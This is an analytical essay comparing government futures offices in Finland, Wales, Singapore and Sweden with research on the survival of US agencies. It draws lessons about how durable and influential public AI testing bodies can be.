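The Finnish Parliament created its Committee for the Future in 1993, two years before Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment. It is a standing committee of 17 members whose counterpart in the government is the prime minister, according to the Parliament of Finland's *Committee for the Future*. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development notes that the members come from all parties and that the committee has a basis in the constitution. Several other legislatures have appointed temporary commissions on long-term questions, but *Encouraging a longer time* (2020) describes the Finnish committee as the only permanent committee in Europe with a specific mandate to study the future.

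Each Finnish government sends Parliament a report on the country's long-term prospects at least once in its term, and the committee drafts Parliament's reply. The committee chooses its other subjects. Parliament pays its administrative costs, and the committee sets its own budget for research, printing and translation, which EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* calls modest. A permanent scientific expert coordinates the research.

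The Committee for the Future has no part in proposing or scrutinising laws, and it advises other committees on future matters only when they ask. Arter (2000) surveyed and interviewed its 17 members for *The Model for Parliaments in the Future* and noted that the committee was not a routine part of the legislative process. Tiihonen (2011), in the committee publication *Revamping the work of the Committee for the Future*, treated this as a strength. She called the committee's powers "adequate and very permissive" and warned that it would lose its character as a think tank if it routinely accepted legal matters.

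The committee stays out of legislation, so it avoids the kind of conflict that helped end Israel's office, whose commissioner could delay members' bills. Its members are legislators from every party, so they can use its work directly. Its influence on particular laws is hard to trace. Its clearest effect is that every government has to discuss the long term with Parliament, whether or not either acts on the discussion.

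### The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires Welsh public bodies to take account of the long term and creates a commissioner to support and monitor them. Welsh ministers fund the office and appoint the commissioner for seven years, longer than a term of the legislature. The commissioner cannot delay a bill or overrule a decision, but can review how a public body is applying the act and make recommendations. The body must take reasonable steps to follow them or publish its reasons for not doing so. Almost none of the AI testing institutes can require such a response.

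The commissioner must also report before each Welsh election. In the 2025 report, Derek Walker made 50 recommendations and said Wales was not on course to meet its long-term goals on nature, climate and health, according to the news site Wales247. Jane Hutt (2025), the minister responsible, thanked him for a "robust" report and called such reports an essential way of holding public bodies to account.

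The evidence of the commissioners' influence is mixed. In 2019 the Welsh government dropped a motorway scheme near Newport that the first commissioner, Sophie Howe, had criticised. The first minister gave cost and environmental harm as his reasons, so her influence on the decision is uncertain. In 2025 Walker's report described cuts to preventive health care as "an act of collective self-sabotage", according to BBC News' *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. A law about future generations should protect preventive care, but after ten years the act had not stopped a health service short of money from cutting it.

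Much of the office's work is now advice. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A year of impact powering change*, which introduces the annual report for 2025–26, counts 492 times that Walker and his team gave advice. The office was still working after the Welsh election of May 2026. The act requires ministers to publish a report on future trends within 12 months of an election, and Walker's team is contributing to it, according to the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Cymru Can The Long View* (2026).

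### Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures

Singapore's defence ministry began experimenting with scenarios in the late 1980s. According to the Centre for Strategic Futures' *Who We Are*, the government set up a Scenario Planning Office under the prime minister in 1995 and added the centre in 2009. That history mentions no statute. Peter Ho, a senior official, founded the centre, which had a dozen or so staff from varied backgrounds when Brunswick Group's *What are the odds* described it.

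Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures looks for trends and possible shocks and trains other officials to do the same. In *Foresight 2014* (2014), it compared itself to a think tank within government, free to study strategic issues that did not yet seem urgent. By 2019 it was part of the Strategy Group in the prime minister's office, alongside teams that plan for population and climate change, according to its *Foresight for Governance in Singapore* (2019). Its findings therefore pass through few steps before reaching the people who write national plans.

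It is much harder to establish how often those people change a plan because of the centre, since most of the exchange happens inside government. Singapore's earlier scenario work is reputed to have helped the country react faster than its neighbours to the Asian financial crisis of 1997, but even if it did, the credit belongs to the centre's predecessors.

In return for this access, the centre gave up public independence. It works for the officials it advises, as the US Strategic Futures Group did, and a prime minister who disliked its forecasts could presumably close it just as easily. No prime minister has had much reason to, because the same party has governed Singapore since 1959 and no incoming government has inherited a centre that was preparing forecasts for its opponents' plans.

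### Sweden's futures secretariat

Sweden's Secretariat for Futures Studies began work in the prime minister's office in autumn 1973. In *Choosing Futures*, Andersson traces the idea to a group chaired by Alva Myrdal, which saw futures studies as a democratic means of reform. The group opposed an international futurology dominated by the Cold War and predictions of global disaster.

The secretariat was meant to support strategic planning and stimulate public debate. Under its first director, the mathematician Lars Ingelstam, it studied working life, energy, natural resources and growth, and Sweden's place in the world, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *History of the Institute*. In 1982 it presented two of its studies, *Care in Society* and *Solar Sweden*, at a symposium in Bonn.

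By then the secretariat had left the prime minister's office. According to On Think Tanks, it became a unit of a national research council in 1980, and the thesis *Framtidens fragmentering* (2023) concludes that it lost its ties to political planning as a result. The Social Democrats, who had founded it, were in opposition then. But they were back in power in 1987, when the government turned it into an independent research foundation, so party rivalry cannot fully explain these changes.

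The foundation still exists as the Institute for Futures Studies. According to its *About us* page, its researchers include sociologists, philosophers, economists and psychologists, and its programme changes every few years. It still serves the secretariat's second purpose but has lost most of the first. It can publish what it likes, but ministers are not required to read its work.

### Survival and influence

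| | Finland | Wales | Singapore | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Standing committee of Parliament | Act of 2015 | No statute in its official history | Independent foundation since 1987 |
| Patron | Parliament, across parties | Welsh ministers | Prime minister's office | Prime minister's office until 1980 |
| Main power | Drafts Parliament's reply to the government | Recommendations that bodies must follow or answer | Access to planners across government | Publishes research |
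| Money and staff | Modest research budget that it sets itself | Funding from Welsh ministers | About a dozen staff | A foundation's own budget |
| What it lacks or lost | A part in lawmaking | Power to stop a decision | Public independence | Its place in government planning |

None of the four can stop a government from doing anything. New Zealand's Commission for the Future was just as weak and lasted about six years, so weakness alone does not explain why the four survived. Three of them have a regular occasion or channel through which politicians or officials use their work, which the New Zealand commission lacked. Sweden's institute lost its channel but survived as a research body that ministers had little reason to use or fear.

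Only some of the four have faced a serious test. The Finnish committee's survival is the most impressive, because the governing coalition has changed many times since 1993. Labour led every Welsh government from the passing of the act to the 2026 election, so the commissioner had not been tested by a change of leading party before then.

An office's age is a poor measure of its worth. Israel's commissioner served for five years, during which bills had to go through his office. Sweden's institute is 53 years old, counting from the start of the secretariat, and has spent most of that time outside government. Its survival could be called a success for Swedish research, but someone who wanted the prime minister to plan for 2050 would see it as the slow closure of a government office.

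### How often US agencies close

Governments have created too few futures offices for anyone to calculate a reliable survival rate, but political scientists have calculated rates for US agencies in general. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those there in 1973. Only 27 of the 1923 agencies, about 15%, had disappeared. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 251 had closed by 1997. The article gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

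Such studies usually use a hazard rate, the chance that an agency will close in a given year if it has survived until then. Suppose a government founds 100 agencies at the same time. If four close in the first year, the hazard is 4%. If six of the remaining 96 close in the second year, the hazard that year is 6 out of 96, or 6.25%, because agencies that have already closed are no longer counted.

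Small differences in the yearly hazard add up to large differences over decades:

| Yearly hazard | Still open after 10 years | Still open after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 97% | 86% |
| 2% | 82% | 36% |
| 4% | 66% | 13% |

Kaufman's result matches the first row, since losing 15% of a group over 50 years means losing about 0.3% a year. Lewis's agencies are close to the last row, with 251 closures in 6,550 agency-years, or an average of 3.8% a year. That is more than ten times Kaufman's rate.

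Much of the difference comes from how the two men chose their agencies. Kaufman started with agencies that existed in 1923, some of them dating from the founding of the republic, so the most fragile had already gone. He also missed every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. If the government had founded ten agencies in 1930 and closed six by 1960, Kaufman would have seen four living agencies and no deaths. He admitted that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity", as *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) notes. Departments also tend to house the core functions of the state, which governments seldom abandon.

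Lewis's figure is higher partly because he counted an agency as closed if it changed its name, location and functions, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. When the Drug Enforcement Administration replaced four narcotics agencies, he recorded four closures, although supporters of drug enforcement had got what they wanted. By this rule, Sweden's secretariat would probably count as closed. The US AI testing centre would not, because it has kept its place in NIST and most of its tasks despite changing its name twice.

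### What protects an agency

Lewis estimated that agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close in a given year as those created by executive action. If the usual chance of closing is 4% a year, a statute would lower it to about 2% and raise the share of agencies surviving 50 years from 13% to 36%.

Political turnover, by contrast, raises the hazard. The hazard was about 67% higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president who held office when the agency was created, which would turn 4% into 6.7%. It also roughly doubled when one party held both Congress and the presidency, because an agency's defenders then had no branch of government from which to protect it. The hazard rose most when full control passed from one party to the other. Lewis put the combined increase at 236%, which more than triples the hazard.

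Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, looked more closely at features that insulate an agency from the president. Holding other features constant, he estimated these chances of surviving 50 years:

| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | Close to 60% | 20% |
| Leaders with fixed terms | 35% | 25% |
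| Regulatory work | 48% | 25% |

Agencies created by statute were 20 to 30 percentage points more likely to survive. Agencies required to balance the parties among their leaders were more than twice as likely to last 50 years as those without that requirement. The evidence was weakest for fixed terms. Boards and commissions without such protections were less likely to survive than agencies with a single head.

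Lewis argues that this is because the political centre of Congress moves more slowly than the presidency. An agency that presidents cannot easily redirect stays close to what Congress wants, so Congress has little reason to close it. This is plausible, but he had to assume it, because nobody has a measure of policy that works across hundreds of agencies. If he is right, insulation is likely to fail when an agency's opponents are in Congress, as they were for the Office of Technology Assessment. Its statute, its board divided equally between the parties and its exemption from White House budget review protected it only from presidents.

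Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of closure peaked about five years after it began. They argue that closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians first wait to learn whether it is any good. Politicians learn mostly from failures, because agencies rarely make the news and the news is usually bad when they do. Agencies were less likely to close when the deficit was high. Severance pay and the cost of moving the work elsewhere can make a closure expensive in the short run.

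Boin and colleagues tested Lewis's conclusions on 63 US New Deal agencies created between 1933 and 1936. Only 16 still existed in 2007. Agencies with a basis in law lasted 37 years on average, compared with 23 for the others, but this effect was not statistically significant once the researchers accounted for other features. Agencies outside the existing bureaucracy were more likely than those inside it to close in their first five or six years, and less likely to close after that. Belonging to a strong department may help a young agency survive but hurt its chances later.

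Political turnover also doesn't explain most of the New Deal closures. Democrats had created these agencies, and 83% of those that closed did so under a Democratic president and Congress. Many had existed to relieve the Depression and had finished their work. Boin and colleagues conclude that no combination of design features guarantees survival, and that founders should leave an agency enough flexibility to adapt. Their sample is small and comes from a single crisis, so their results qualify Lewis's findings more than they overturn them.

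### How far the evidence carries

Lewis left out advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too small for the government's official manual. His data included the Office of Technology Assessment, but most futures offices resemble the bodies he excluded. A testing centre of 30 people inside NIST might also have been excluded. American rates may also be a poor guide to other countries. *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations* (Glor, 2013) compared published studies of how often companies, charities and public bodies disappear, and found the highest average rates in the US federal government.

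Researchers tend to study the futures offices that became famous. Finland's committee attracts attention as a model and Israel's commissioner as a warning, while an obscure office that closed after three years may have left no literature. If governments had set up 40 weak futures offices and 36 had closed unnoticed, a writer who studied the four survivors might advise the next founder to avoid strong powers, even though 90% of the weak offices had failed.

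The studies of US agencies are less vulnerable to this because they start from official lists and include the failures. They can still be misleading about why agencies last, because Congress may give a statute and fixed terms to the agencies it already values most, and those agencies might have lasted without these protections. Lewis tried to account for this by including the politics of the year each agency began, but support for a particular agency is harder to measure.

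AI testing bodies also differ from futures offices in ways that affect their chances of survival. A test result can hurt a named company just before a release, whereas a forecast about 2050 seldom causes immediate embarrassment. If politicians do learn mainly from failures, testers are at a disadvantage, because the public will hear about a danger they missed but may never hear about one they found and a developer quietly fixed. But testers also have regular customers. Companies that want their models checked and security agencies that want to know what those models can do have a more immediate use for this work than most ministers have for long-range scenarios.

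An AI testing body would lose more than the futures offices did by accepting the terms that let them survive. Sweden's researchers could move to a foundation and keep studying energy and working life from public sources. A testing body that left government in the same way might lose its security clearances, classified information and early access to models, and without these it could not do much of its job. Finland's committee can stay out of individual decisions because its subject is the long term, but a body that assesses a model before release is useful mainly for deciding whether to release it, and someone has to make that decision within weeks.

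Survival is an especially weak test for such a body. By Lewis's definition, the US centre survived 2025 and 2026 because the government neither closed it nor took away all its functions. But during that time it lost directors, was told to pause its public reports, and had little apparent influence on the decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6.
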